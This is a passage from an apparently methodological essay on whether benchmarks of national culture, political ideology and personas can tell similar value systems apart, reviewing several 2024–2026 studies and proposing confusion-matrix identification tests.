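- the full confusion matrix in counts, with the baseline, any neutral control and the "none" column
- the lift of every value system, and the specificity margin with its interval and the name of the closest rival
- the numbers of scenarios, wordings, responses and training runs, with separate results for each run
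- the separating questions, the rule for assigning sets to columns and the judge's error rates
- the comparisons planned in advance and the total number made
- the formula for every summary score.

Opitz examined 42 overview papers on classification contests and found that only 24% gave a formula for their main measure. Omitting the formula can leave a score ambiguous, because two different formulas are called "macro F1" and their results can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

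## What benchmarks of national culture and worldview can separate

Benchmarks of national culture usually measure how closely a model's answers match survey responses from one country. A model's answers can move closer to those responses without the model learning anything specific to that country, because people in similar countries answer many questions similarly. Only some studies also report how far the model's answers moved toward those of other countries.

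### How a survey benchmark works

Many of these benchmarks use the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries the same questions about religion, family, work and politics. The evaluator puts the questions to a model, often telling it to answer as someone from a particular country, and compares its answers with the responses from that country. One question asks how important God is in the person's life, from 1 (not at all important) to 10 (very important). For ordered scales like this, a common measure is the *Wasserstein distance*, which reflects how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set into the other. With ten options it is

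W = (|F(1) − G(1)| + |F(2) − G(2)| + … + |F(9) − G(9)|) / 9

where F(k) is the share of the model's answers that are k or lower, and G(k) is the same share in the country.

Suppose everyone in country A answers 7, everyone in country B answers 8, and an untrained model always answers 5. The model's distance is 0.22 from A and 0.33 from B. If training on A's answers raises the model's answer to 6, both distances fall by 0.11. An evaluator who measured only the distance to A would call the training a success, even though it moved the model just as far toward B.

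Adding questions to a benchmark helps separate two countries' values only if people in those countries answer the questions differently. If the countries are a distance d apart, training can bring a model closer to one than to the other by a difference of at most 2d. For example, when d is 0.05, training that brings a model 0.15 closer to one country must bring it at least 0.05 closer to the other.

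Combining many questions into one scale can make very different countries look alike. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared AI advice with survey scores that run from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Mexico scored 3.32, South Korea 3.33 and Germany 3.38, so a model that scored 3.35 would be within 0.03 of all three.

### Training on Americans, moving toward Slovaks

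Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, did measure countries other than the target. They had models answer the question about God as a member of each of 63 groups from the United States, Slovakia and China, described by sex, age and education. They then fine-tuned Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, on the five groups it had represented worst, all American. The training data gave each group's most common answers to 236 other survey questions, none about religion.

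The table shows how Bielik's distance from each set of groups changed on the question about God.

| Groups | Number | Average change in distance | Moved closer | Moved further away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans used in training | 5 | −0.058 | 5 | 0 |
| Other Americans | 12 | +0.008 | 6 | 6 |
| Slovaks | 23 | −0.032 | 20 | 3 |
| Chinese | 23 | +0.077 | 3 | 20 |

Fine-tuning on five American groups brought the model closer to those groups. But across all 17 American groups, the distance fell by only about 0.011 on average, roughly a third of the decrease for Slovaks.

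This is probably because the training raised the model's answers for everyone. The average answer is 6.7 in the United States, 6.4 in Slovakia and 2.8 in China. Before training, Bielik answered 5 about 90% of the time for one of the American groups, so higher answers brought it closer to many Americans and most Slovaks but further from the Chinese. The average change over the 58 untrained groups was small and not statistically significant, because changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out.

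With a single test question, a model's answer can only move up or down, so this experiment can't show whether Bielik learned anything that distinguishes Americans from Slovaks. The same procedure failed on a smaller Chinese model, Qwen3 4B, which ended up further from four of the five Chinese groups it was trained on and closer to 15 of the 17 American groups.

### Large contrasts and small ones

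Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, used a much wider set of questions. They put 101 questions based on the World Values Survey to four models, covering 13 countries and seven languages. In one condition, the model saw only the question in the local language. In the others, the prompt said that the user came from the country, told the model to answer as if it did, or asked it to predict how someone from there would answer. They measured the gain from each prompt as

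gain = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

where H is the distribution of the country's survey responses, B is the model's answer to the plain question in English, R is its answer to the prompt under test, and d is the distance.

Asking for a prediction gave the largest gains for three of the four models. With GPT-5.4, the average distance fell from 0.343 to 0.270. But the gains from this prompt varied greatly by country.

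| Country | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt, Jordan and Morocco (average) | 0.114 | 0.088 |
| India | 0.093 | 0.042 |
| Russia | 0.081 | 0.032 |
| United States | 0.025 | −0.012 |
| Canada | 0.018 | −0.030 |
| Great Britain | 0.010 | −0.020 |

Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that models handle large contrasts between countries more easily than fine distinctions among similar ones. Qwen changed its answers for the last three countries, but only about a quarter of them improved and about 40% got worse. Most of the repeated errors were on trust in institutions, democracy and corruption. The models did much better on religion, where a rough stereotype is often enough to get closer to the right answer.

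Small gains are partly to be expected for countries where the model's default answers need little correction. The study compares each answer only with the matching country, so it doesn't show whether the British answers fit Britain better than Canada. The large gains have the same limitation, since a model that gave the same generic religious and traditional answers for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco could gain on all three without distinguishing between them. Because the Canadian data came only from people who took the survey in French, the study doesn't test the closest comparison, between English-speaking Canadians and Americans.

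Each model also gave only one answer per question and prompt. On an ordered scale, the single answer closest to a country's responses is the median, so the closest answer is the same for two countries with the same median, even if people in one country largely agree and people in the other are deeply divided.

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, directly measured how far models' scores were from a rival country's. They gave eight models a 24-question survey based on social psychologist Geert Hofstede's work. The survey produces six scores, including individualism and long-term orientation. They told the models to answer as a person from one of six countries, then added up the differences between the models' six scores and each country's.

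When the prompt named France, all eight models were closer to the United States than to France. Their average distance was 186 points from France and 114 from the United States. When the prompt named the United States, their average distance from the United States was almost the same, at 112. GPT-5 was even closer to the United States when it answered as a French person (74.7) than when it answered as an American (82.8).

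The exact distances depend on six constants, which Luther and Brown set so that the scores centred on 50. Other constants would shift every model's scores equally and could change which country is nearest. Subtracting a model's American scores from its French ones cancels the constants, so an evaluator can compare the result with the real difference between the two countries.

### How far apart models place countries

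A model that fails to separate similar countries may be pulling all countries toward a common average. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested this with 40 countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which summarises survey answers on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. Four models estimated what share of each country's people would choose each answer to ten survey items. For each axis, the researchers then calculated

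spread ratio = standard deviation of the model's 40 positions / standard deviation of the 40 survey positions

A ratio below 1 means that the model crowds the countries together. Three of the eight combinations of model and axis had ratios significantly below 1. Claude Opus 4.8 had a ratio of 0.65 on the traditional–secular axis and 0.88 on the survival–self-expression axis, and Qwen3.6-Plus had 0.77 on the survival–self-expression axis. The other five ratios did not differ significantly from 1, so crowding is not a general problem on this map.

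However, a ratio of 1 doesn't show that a model can separate neighbours. The ratio would stay the same if the model swapped two countries' positions, and it depends mostly on countries far from the average. The placement errors are more informative. Gemini 3.6 Flash was the most accurate, with an average error of 0.153, and Qwen the least, at 0.238. Both errors are smaller than the average country's distance from the centre of the map, which is 0.40.

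But these errors are large compared with the gaps between neighbouring countries. All 40 countries lie within about 0.7 of the centre on each axis. If they were scattered at random over that square, each one's nearest neighbour would be about 0.12 away on average, and the real countries are probably closer together because they cluster toward the centre. So even Gemini's estimate for a country would often be closest to a different country. Before testing this, an evaluator could remove the part of the error that is the same for every country. Qwen, for example, placed countries 0.118 too far toward self-expression on average.

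Benchmarks can also test whether a model separates a country's current values from its similar past ones. When the prompt named a country but no year, Claude's estimate matched the latest survey better than older ones for only 36% of the countries whose values had measurably changed. On average, the best match was 7.0 years older than the latest survey for Claude and 4.5 years older for Gemini. Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt made almost no difference.

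### Whose answers represent a country

An identification test also needs countries whose people answer differently. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied such differences in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Their dataset, Re³Culture, draws on more than 700 participants who filled in values questionnaires and explained how they would handle everyday dilemmas. The researchers compared each country's full sample with random subsets of that sample and with the samples from the other three countries.

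A study of four countries found that data from another country can't replace data from the target country. Even small random samples from the target country were closer to its full sample than the other countries were. This comparison favours the random samples because they are part of the full sample. Comparing two separate halves of the full sample would be fairer. The result still suggests that people in these four countries differ enough for a test to separate them.

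Demographic groups within a country can differ almost as much as countries do. On a questionnaire about Schwartz's values, the average difference was 0.306 between groups in the same country and 0.354 between countries. The averages for small groups are less precise, which inflates these differences. Still, a model that answers like young Japanese adults may differ from Japanese people as a whole, and Yao and colleagues found that models resembled adults under 45 more than older people.

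Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, used the European Social Survey to score how closely the answers of 50,116 people in 30 countries matched those of each of ten models. Depending on the model, country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in these scores. Wightman and colleagues consider this substantial, because 15 personal characteristics, including education, income and religion, together explained no more. But most of the variation was among people in the same country.

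This affects how many simulated people an identification test needs. Suppose country explains 20% of the variation in scores, and two countries' averages differ by one standard deviation of the country averages. One person's score would identify the right country about 60% of the time, while the average score of 50 people would do so about 96% of the time. An evaluator should therefore simulate a whole sample for each country instead of one typical citizen.

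How much country explains also depends on the questions. For the GPT and DeepSeek models, it explained much less when the researchers used only the 21 questions about personal values, such as how much someone resembles a person who values security. The full set also includes questions on topics such as gay rights, climate change and European unification. These questions probably separate countries better, though the answers may reflect current politics more than lasting cultural differences.

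The study also compares religious denominations. Protestants' answers matched the models' more closely than Catholics' did, and more closely than those of Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. This doesn't show that a model can distinguish Catholic values from Protestant ones, because the researchers never asked the models to answer as either. Two groups can also have the same score while disagreeing with a model about different things. To test the distinction, an evaluator could ask a model to answer as a German Catholic and as a German Protestant, then compare both sets of answers with the survey responses of both groups. Using a single country would avoid mistaking national differences for religious ones.

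### What a worldview survey can tell apart

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, looked at broader beliefs, such as whether the world is safe and where morality comes from. They gave eight models two psychological surveys, ten times each. The first has 18 items on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The second has 42 questions, with 119 possible positions, on topics such as human nature, truth and the purpose of life.

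On average, the models rated the world as less good, safe, enticing and alive than 5,171 people did. Training after pretraining may explain this, because the base version of Llama 3.1 70B answered much more like people than the assistant version did. In the second survey, all eight models agreed on 53 of the 119 positions, so those positions can't separate the models. Collectivism was more useful, because only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B endorsed it.

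Lopez-Sola and colleagues measured how consistent the survey answers were, but did not test whether the survey can identify a worldview among similar ones. On average, two runs of the same model differed on 13% of the 42 questions (five or six), and runs of two different models differed on 22% (about nine). Two runs of DeepSeek differed on 21%, nearly as many as runs of two different models, so one run would be weak evidence of which model had answered.

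The researchers came closest to comparing similar value systems when they used two prompts, one telling the model it was a tax accountant and the other telling it that it was a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes. The second prompt changed more positions, especially moral and social ones, so the survey did detect a difference. But a law-abiding accountant and one who breaks the law disagree about something basic. The researchers also had no independent answer key for either character, so they could show that the answers differed but not whether either set was right.

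Two other results suggest that the survey might not distinguish between similar spiritual outlooks. A prompt based on mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and boundless care shifted the models' answers towards the views that truth is relative, nature is conscious and human actions are determined. Long, open-ended conversations between two copies of a model also shifted answers towards these three views, without that prompt. An evaluator who saw only these shifts couldn't tell whether a model had learned the four principles or a vaguer spirituality. A question about whether each person has a permanent self might help, because many spiritual traditions teach that we do, whereas the Buddhist idea of emptiness rules it out.

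### Turning a survey benchmark into an identification test

To adapt a survey benchmark, the evaluator compares the model's answers for each country with the survey responses from every country, not just the matching one. The table shows invented distances for a model that answered once with no country specified and once for each of four countries.

| Model's answers for | Survey: Great Britain | Survey: Canada | Survey: United States | Survey: Jordan |
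|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Great Britain | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Canada | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| United States | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Jordan | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

A standard benchmark would show only that the distance to the matching country fell in all four cases, by 0.04 for Great Britain, 0.05 for Canada and the United States, and 0.20 for Jordan. The identification test, which finds the nearest survey in each row, picks the right country for Canada, the United States and Jordan, but the British answers are nearest to Canada. The British prompt reduced the distances to Canada and Great Britain by the same amount, 0.04, so the reduction doesn't show whether the model can separate the two.

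Some countries are easier to match than others, so they can come out as the closest match too often. On the question about God, for example, 52% of Chinese respondents gave the same answer, and Czolgowski and Iyasele think this is why two of their three models were closest to China. Reading down a column avoids this problem because it compares every set of answers with the same survey. In the British column, the British answers are the closest, but they lead the Canadian ones by only 0.01, so the evaluator should treat the two countries as unseparated.

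One table doesn't show how reliable each match is, but a bootstrap over the questions does, by counting how often each set of answers matches each country. These counts can go into a confusion matrix, with a "none" column for answers that are far from every country, like those of most of the 106 models that Zhang and colleagues mapped.

Testing real people shows how well a model could be expected to do. The evaluator leaves 100 respondents from each country out of the survey averages and runs the same test on them. If samples of British people match Canada 20% of the time, these questions can't reliably separate the two countries. A model that makes the same mistake equally often may be representing Britain well.

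Researchers who already have the models' answers don't need to query the models again. Wedgwood and colleagues could compare the models' answers for each of their 13 countries with the survey responses from all 13, and Daryani and colleagues could do the same for 40 countries. The rows can also be models trained on different countries, and the columns can be any groups that took the same survey, such as religious denominations. A column can also hold the answers that a moral theory implies, as in the example of the two people with unequal welfare.

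## What political benchmarks can separate

Researchers score a model's politics in two main ways. An *axis test* averages the model's answers into a position on one or two scales, such as left to right. *Party matching* compares the answers with those of real parties, issue by issue. Two parties can have the same average position but disagree on almost every issue, so an axis test may fail to separate them no matter how many questions it has.

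### Two parties at the same point

The Political Compass Test is a common axis test. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave the test's 62 statements to seven open models answering as 200,000 invented people. They acknowledge that the test's two coordinates leave out much of what a person believes, but the fixed format made more than 260 million answers easy to compare.

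The table shows how much two coordinates can hide. Both parties are invented.

| Statement | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| The state should own the railways | Yes | No |
| Inheritance tax should rise | No | Yes |
| Cannabis should be legal | Yes | No |
| The country should accept more refugees | No | Yes |

On the economic axis, a yes to either of the first two statements moves a party one step left, and a no moves it one step right. On the social axis, a yes to either of the last two moves it one step towards libertarian, and a no moves it one step towards authoritarian. Both parties are exactly in the centre, although they disagree on all four statements. If a developer trained a model on Party A's programme and it learned Party B's instead, an axis test would still show a perfect match with Party A. With ten yes-or-no statements on each axis, 63,504 different sets of answers give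 a position exactly in the centre.

Party matching separates A from B immediately. It works less well for real allies, because the questions they answer alike reduce the measured difference between them.

### Votes in three parliaments

Parliamentary votes cover far more issues than a questionnaire does. For *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected 2,701 Dutch motions with the votes of 15 parties, 10,584 Norwegian motions with the votes of 9, and 2,480 Spanish motions with the votes of 10. They removed the preambles, which often contain persuasive language, and told small or older models such as Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini to vote for or against each motion. In the Spanish test, the models could also abstain.

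They scored the votes with both an axis test and party matching. For the axis test, they used the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate parties on an economic left–right scale and on a cultural scale from green and libertarian to traditional and authoritarian. They fitted a statistical model that predicts a party's ratings from its votes, then applied it to the language models' votes. When they left out one party at a time, the statistical model's predictions accounted for 81–97% of the variation in the ratings. For party matching, they counted how often each language model voted the same way as each party.

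In the Dutch case, the two methods mostly identified different parties as closest to the models. On the cultural scale, the models scored about 5 to 6, near the Christian parties CDA and ChristenUnie. But they voted most often with left-wing parties, including the Party for the Animals and the green and social democratic alliance GL-PvdA, which score 1 to 2 on that scale. Chen and colleagues emphasise that both methods put the models left of centre, which is true on the economic scale.

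Either method could be misleading here. Careless votes weaken the patterns that the statistical model relies on, which can move a language model away from the extremes. With agreement rates, a language model that votes for nearly every motion will agree most with the parties that support the most motions, whatever their politics. An evaluator could check for this by scoring an imaginary model that always votes "for".

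Two axes can miss political differences between parties. In the Spanish results, the models landed closest to the centre-left PSOE and two Catalan nationalist parties, ERC and Junts. Catalan independence is one of the main issues that divide PSOE from the other two, but it has no axis of its own.

Chen and colleagues did not compare errors between allied and opposed parties or test whether the nearest parties can be separated, though their data are well suited to that test. If two Dutch parties voted alike on 85% of the motions, they would differ on about 405, compared with about six statements in a 38-statement Wahl-O-Mat. If those 405 motions were independent, an evaluator would have about an 80% chance of detecting that a model sides with one of the parties on 57% of them. Motions from the same debate are related, so the real test would be somewhat less sensitive.

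The prompt should omit who proposed a motion. When Chen and colleagues attributed the same motions to right-wing parties, most of the models supported them less often. A test that includes the party's name therefore partly measures the name's effect on the model's answers.

### Knowing the order but not the position

Many tests name a party and depend on the model having learned what it stands for. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, tested this in seven models, using four parties from Japan and four from South Korea. They took the correct answers from the Manifesto Project, whose coders record what percentage of a manifesto deals with each issue. Attia and Chudziak sorted these percentages into four levels, from less than 1% to more than 10%.

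The model answered two kinds of question about each issue. It either chose a level for one party or named which of four parties gave the issue the most and the least emphasis. The table compares the percentage of correct answers with the highest percentage possible from giving the same answer every time.

| Task | Models | Best fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58.1 | 22.2 |
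| Name the party with the least emphasis | 48.3 | 27.8 |
| Choose the exact level | 22.4 | 37.9 |
| Choose a level no more than one away | 58.8 | 80.7 |

The models could often order the parties correctly, but always answering "not a stated priority" would have been more accurate than the levels they assigned. They generally set the levels too high, calling an issue a moderate or core priority in 72.2% of cases when the correct figure was 33.7%. Because most of the errors went in the same direction, the parties often stayed in the right order. The models could use the scale, since they chose the right level 95.6% of the time when the prompt stated it.

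If a model misplaces two allied parties by the same amount in the same direction, it can seem to confuse them even when it can tell them apart. Suppose a party is really at level 1 and its ally at level 2, and the model puts both one level too high. Its answer for the first party then matches the ally's real position, although it has the order right. An evaluator can avoid this mistake by comparing the model's two answers with each other, which cancels the shared shift. Putting both programmes in the prompt also helps, but it tests whether the model can apply a programme, not whether it remembers one.

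Attia and Chudziak tested whether models confuse a party with its rivals. Answers that were wrong by two or more levels matched a rival's real level 15.8% of the time, less than the 19.2% expected by chance. But this count leaves out answers that were wrong by one level, which made up 36.4% of the total and are the most likely to match a close ally's level. The count also treats allies and opponents alike. Because the levels measure how much a party writes about an issue rather than which side it takes, models may know the parties' positions better than these results suggest.

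### Speaking as a party leader

In *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024) compared each simulated party leader with all six main parties, so their results show which parties the model mixed up. They told ChatGPT-3.5 that it was the parliamentary leader of one of the parties and asked whether it agreed with each of 418 Wahl-O-Mat statements from ten state elections and one federal election. They scored the answers with the Wahl-O-Mat's matching rule, described earlier.

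The table gives the percentage agreement with each party. The first row is the model without a role.

| Role | Left | Greens | SPD | CDU/CSU | FDP | AfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 63.5 | 61.6 | 54.7 | 53.3 | 43.3 |
| Left leader | 65.4 | 67.1 | 64.6 | 49.0 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Greens leader | 66.2 | 70.0 | 66.5 | 48.1 | 46.5 | 37.9 |
| SPD leader | 65.4 | 68.2 | 66.7 | 50.4 | 49.8 | 39.8 |
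| CDU/CSU leader | 45.5 | 49.6 | 53.9 | 67.8 | 64.4 | 52.5 |
| FDP leader | 54.8 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 58.3 | 61.0 | 46.4 |
| AfD leader | 45.1 | 45.8 | 50.8 | 63.8 | 63.7 | 55.9 |

When the model answered as each of six party leaders, its answers were closest to the leader's own party in only three cases. As the leader of the Left or the SPD, it agreed most with the Greens, and as the AfD's leader, it agreed most with the CDU/CSU. In all three errors, the closest party was on the same side of politics as the leader's own. The FDP result barely counts as a success, because the model's agreement with the FDP was only 0.7 points higher than with the SPD, and repeated runs varied by about one point. The model also agreed with the FDP more when answering as the CDU/CSU or AfD leader than when answering as the FDP's leader.

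The model already agreed most with the Greens before it had a role, so the rises over the baseline are a fairer comparison. When the model spoke as the Left's leader, its agreement with the Left rose by 6.6 points and with the Greens by 3.6, a specificity margin of 3.0 points. The margins for the FDP, AfD and CDU/CSU leaders are 4.1, 2.2 and 1.9. For the Greens and SPD leaders they are negative, at −0.9 and −1.5, because agreement with the Left rose more than agreement with the leader's own party. Batzner and colleagues' figures for these two leaders contradict their statement that the named party had the largest relative change.

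The CDU/CSU leader's margin is small, but agreement rose substantially across the cluster: by 13.1 points with the CDU/CSU, 11.2 with the FDP and 9.3 with the AfD. Agreement with these parties rose together in a similar way in the economics-trained models. More neutral answers can't explain the rise here, because they would have lowered agreement with the CDU/CSU and FDP toward 50%, and it rose to well over 60%.

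Batzner and colleagues point out that the AfD leader's answers fitted two other parties better, but they don't compare errors between allied and opposed parties in general. A newer model would probably do better than ChatGPT-3.5, which they tested in May 2024. An evaluator could repeat the experiment and fill in the same table.

### Advising voters

A model that advises voters has to choose between similar parties for each person. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election. Each had placed themselves on a scale from 1 to 11 for taxes and social services, immigration, and climate policy, and had rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. For comparison, Atkinson and Saproza scored every party with the formula

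score = −(w₁|x₁ − z₁| + w₂|x₂ − z₂| + w₃|x₃ − z₃|)

where x is the voter's position on an issue, z is the party's position according to the Chapel Hill experts, and w is the importance of the issue to the voter. The party with the highest score is the best match.

Gemini recommended the same party as the formula to just under 70% of the voters. It recommended the AfD to 29% of all voters, compared with 19% for the formula, and Die Linke (the Left) to under 2%, compared with 5%. The errors were mostly between parties in the same bloc. The extra AfD recommendations went mainly to voters whose best match was the CDU/CSU or the FDP, and Gemini recommended the SPD to most of the voters who matched Die Linke. The main exception was that it recommended the CDU/CSU to a significant number of voters who matched the SPD.

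Atkinson and Saproza describe this pattern but don't give an error rate for each pair of parties. They put three parties in each bloc and treat a seventh, the BSW, as ambiguous. If Gemini's errors had been spread evenly over the six wrong parties, a third would have fallen in the same bloc as the correct party. But Gemini recommended the AfD so often that the shuffled null model described earlier would be a better test of whether it confuses parties in the same bloc.

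A small misjudgement of one party's position can produce such errors. For example, a voter might be at 10 on immigration (where 11 is the most restrictive), 4 on taxes and 8 on climate, with importance ratings of 5, 3 and 2. If one party is at 9, 3 and 8, its score is −(5 + 3 + 0) = −8. If a second party is at 11, 4 and 10, its score is −(5 + 0 + 4) = −9, so the first party is the better match. But an adviser who wrongly puts the first party at 8 on immigration gives it −13 and recommends the second. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that Gemini may have recommended the AfD to voters because it treated the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do.

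Voting advice in Japan shows a similar pull toward a single party. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, gave five models 36,300 invented voter profiles during the country's 2026 election. For profiles with left-leaning positions, all five models converged on the Communist Party. In a confusion matrix, voters who belong in the columns of other left-wing parties would appear in the Communist column.

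### What "no clear party" means

A model can also seem close to no party in particular. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, a study led by Chalmers University of Technology, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models before Sweden's 2026 parliamentary election. They combined each of 107 policy proposals from three Swedish voting-advice tools with 77 writing tasks, such as an essay or a short blog post. They wrote a neutral, a positive and a negative version of each request and collected 148,302 texts from the six models. They compared the models' positions with those of the eight parties in parliament.

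The Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) summarises this as "no clear party-political affiliation".

This doesn't mean that the models are equally close to every party. Although there are 148,302 texts, each party has only one position per issue, so a comparison of two parties rests on at most 107 issues. Issues on which the two parties agree can't separate them. Suppose two allies agree on 80 issues, and the model sides with the first on 17 of the other 27 and with the second on 10. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 25% of the time. Eight parties make 28 pairs, and to meet Holm's strictest threshold for significance,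 the model would have to side with one ally on at least 22 of the 27 issues.

For opponents who disagree on 80 of the 107 issues, siding with one party on 55 of those would be enough to show that a model favours it. A "no clear party" result is therefore fairly good evidence that a model doesn't favour one bloc over the other, but weak evidence that it doesn't favour one ally over another. Even if a model matched one party exactly on most issues, the test could fail to separate that party from its closest ally.

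The distance to each party combines all the issues into one number, so it can hide strong but opposite views, just as an average position on a political scale can. In the Swedish study, ChatGPT more often wrote neutral or ambivalent text, while Grok differed most from the other models on topics such as migration, crime and gender. Yet neither model was significantly closer to one party than to another.

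Bruinsma and colleagues studied the models' default positions and did not ask them to represent a party, so they could not measure how often a model confuses one party with another, whether allied or opposed. An evaluator could reuse their issues to test this with the Moderates and the Christian Democrats, two parties in Sweden's governing coalition before the election. The evaluator would tell each model to write as one of these parties and score only the issues on which they differ.

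### Controllability and accuracy

*Controllability* is how far and how reliably instructions can move a model. Accuracy is whether the model ends up with the views the instructions call for. When playing the AfD's leader, ChatGPT-3.5 moved 12.7 points toward the AfD, the second-largest move of any role toward its own party. Its answers still fitted the CDU/CSU better than the AfD.

In the political-axis audit by Bućan and colleagues, the models were highly controllable. The prompts explained about 88% of the variation on the economic axis and 93% on the social one, while the identity of the model explained less than 3%. The prompts' share is high partly because they were written to cover a wide range of ideologies. They described general outlooks rather than real parties, so the answers could not be checked against a published programme. Bućan and colleagues chose this design to avoid depending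 on what models know about parties, and they say they measured controllability, not the correctness of the positions.

Stronger instructions don't necessarily bring a model closer to the target. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers under the most extreme left-wing prompt than under the milder one before it.

The models also had trouble with unusual combinations of views. In a smaller experiment, Bućan and colleagues wrote prompts that combined an economic position with a social one. All seven models came closer to the target, by 5.8 to 12.9 points on average, when it paired left with progressive or right with traditional than when it used the opposite pairings. In another experiment, a prompt for an authoritarian supporter of free markets also made all seven models socially traditional, although it didn't mention the progressive-traditional axis. The questionnaire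 may be partly responsible, since its statements can link the axes.

This matters for parties that don't fit the usual pairings. The BSW, for example, combines left-wing economic policies with a restrictive line on immigration. In the voting-advice study, Gemini hardly ever recommended the BSW, and it recommended the AfD to a sizeable share of the voters whose views matched the BSW. This fits the same tendency, but the BSW is also a small, new party, and Gemini's training data probably contains less text about it. An evaluator could distinguish these explanations by giving the model the party's programme and asking it to answer again.

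### Parties that change

Party matching also assumes that a party has one set of positions, but parties are coalitions, and they change. Two Dutch parties, GL and PvdA, merged during the period that Chen and colleagues studied, and another, NSC, did not exist when that period began. In GermanPartiesQA, the answer key combines answers from different states and years. The model answered as a federal leader, but its score depended partly on questions such as whether shops in Bavaria should stay open after 8 p.m. Its answers could therefore represent the leader correctly and still differ from the key.

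Parties change over time, so the evaluator can use a dated document as the target, such as a party's programme for one election. An older programme of the same party is then a useful neighbour, because a model may have learned the party's former positions. Mergers also need care. Chen and colleagues recorded a 0 whenever GL and PvdA had voted differently, which suits a study of the merged party but removes every motion that could separate the original two.

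Disagreement within a party limits how precisely any test can identify it. Danish candidate tests, in which candidates respond to political statements, could show where that limit lies. If a fifth of one party's candidates gave answers closer to those of an allied party, an evaluator shouldn't expect a model to match the right party every time. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), a Danish team has already put statements from these tests to several leading chatbots, although it mapped their answers on two dimensions.

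Some uses also don't require exact identification. Gemini and the formula gave different answers for nearly a third of the German voters, but only about 12% would have ended up with a party further from their views than the one they voted for. A developer of a voting adviser might therefore accept some confusion between the SPD and the Greens but not between the CDU/CSU and the AfD. They can choose which pairs matter before the test and write enough questions to distinguish the parties in each pair.

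## What persona benchmarks can separate

A persona benchmark tests how well a model can play a particular person or character. Most measure whether a response fits the persona. An *attribution test* is stricter, because a judge or classifier has to pick which of many personas produced the response.

Suppose a model playing a persona that puts tradition first decides to spend a holiday with its family. That decision would fit a persona that puts conformity or benevolence first equally well. A judge who is asked only whether the response fits the persona would pass it under all three descriptions. A judge who has to choose one of the three would be right about a third of the time, which shows that the response doesn't separate them.

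*AgentPersonaBench* (2026) tests whether a model's behavior fits a persona. Its median pass rate for values was at least 71.4% in surveys, chats, websites and apps, but a pass doesn't show whether a similar persona would also have passed. *MatrAIx* (2026) compares personas at opposite extremes of a trait, such as programmers who comment their code extensively and programmers who write no comments. The hard test set in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* substitutes a different trait, but each question still covers only one description.

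Attribution also has a weakness, because an inaccurate persona can still be easy to recognise. For example, a model that plays every conservative as a monarchist would misrepresent most conservatives. An evaluator therefore also needs to compare the model's answers with those of people who hold the view.

### Seventeen central bankers

Helm and Dassori (2026), in *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, simulated 17 of the 19 members of the committee that sets the US central bank's interest rate. They collected 24,333 statements from the members' speeches, testimony, meeting transcripts and press conferences. Each persona was GPT-4o mini with a member's biography in its system prompt. For each question, the model also received the few statements by that member most similar to the question.

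All 17 personas answered the same 30 questions, such as whether low inflation should take priority over employment. Helm and Dassori converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording, then trained a linear classifier to identify which persona gave it. They used *leave-one-query-out* testing, in which the classifier learns from the answers to 29 questions and is tested on the answers to the remaining one, with each question left out in turn. Random guessing would be right 5.9% of the time.

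A few statements from a person helped the model much more than a biography did. With only a biography, average recall was 13%, and five of the 17 personas were below chance. With three statements per question, average recall rose to 48%, and every persona was at 30% or higher.

The errors were spread across the committee rather than concentrated on one similar persona. If a persona has a recall of 30% and its errors are spread evenly, each of the 16 others receives about 4% of its answers. Over 30 answers, that is nine for the right persona and one or two for each of the others, so combining the answers should identify even the hardest personas. But 30 answers are too few to rule out a moderate confusion between two personas, because even with evenly spread errors, one of the 16 others would quite often receive four answers by chance.

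Helm and Dassori also checked whether the personas resembled the real members. They projected the answers onto a scale from "dove" (favouring lower rates) to "hawk" (favouring higher rates) and compared the order with the members' reputations. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.63, so about 82% of pairs were in the right order. The answers therefore reflected some of the members' policy views, but this doesn't show that the classifier used those views to tell the personas apart.

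### Why centrists are hardest to identify

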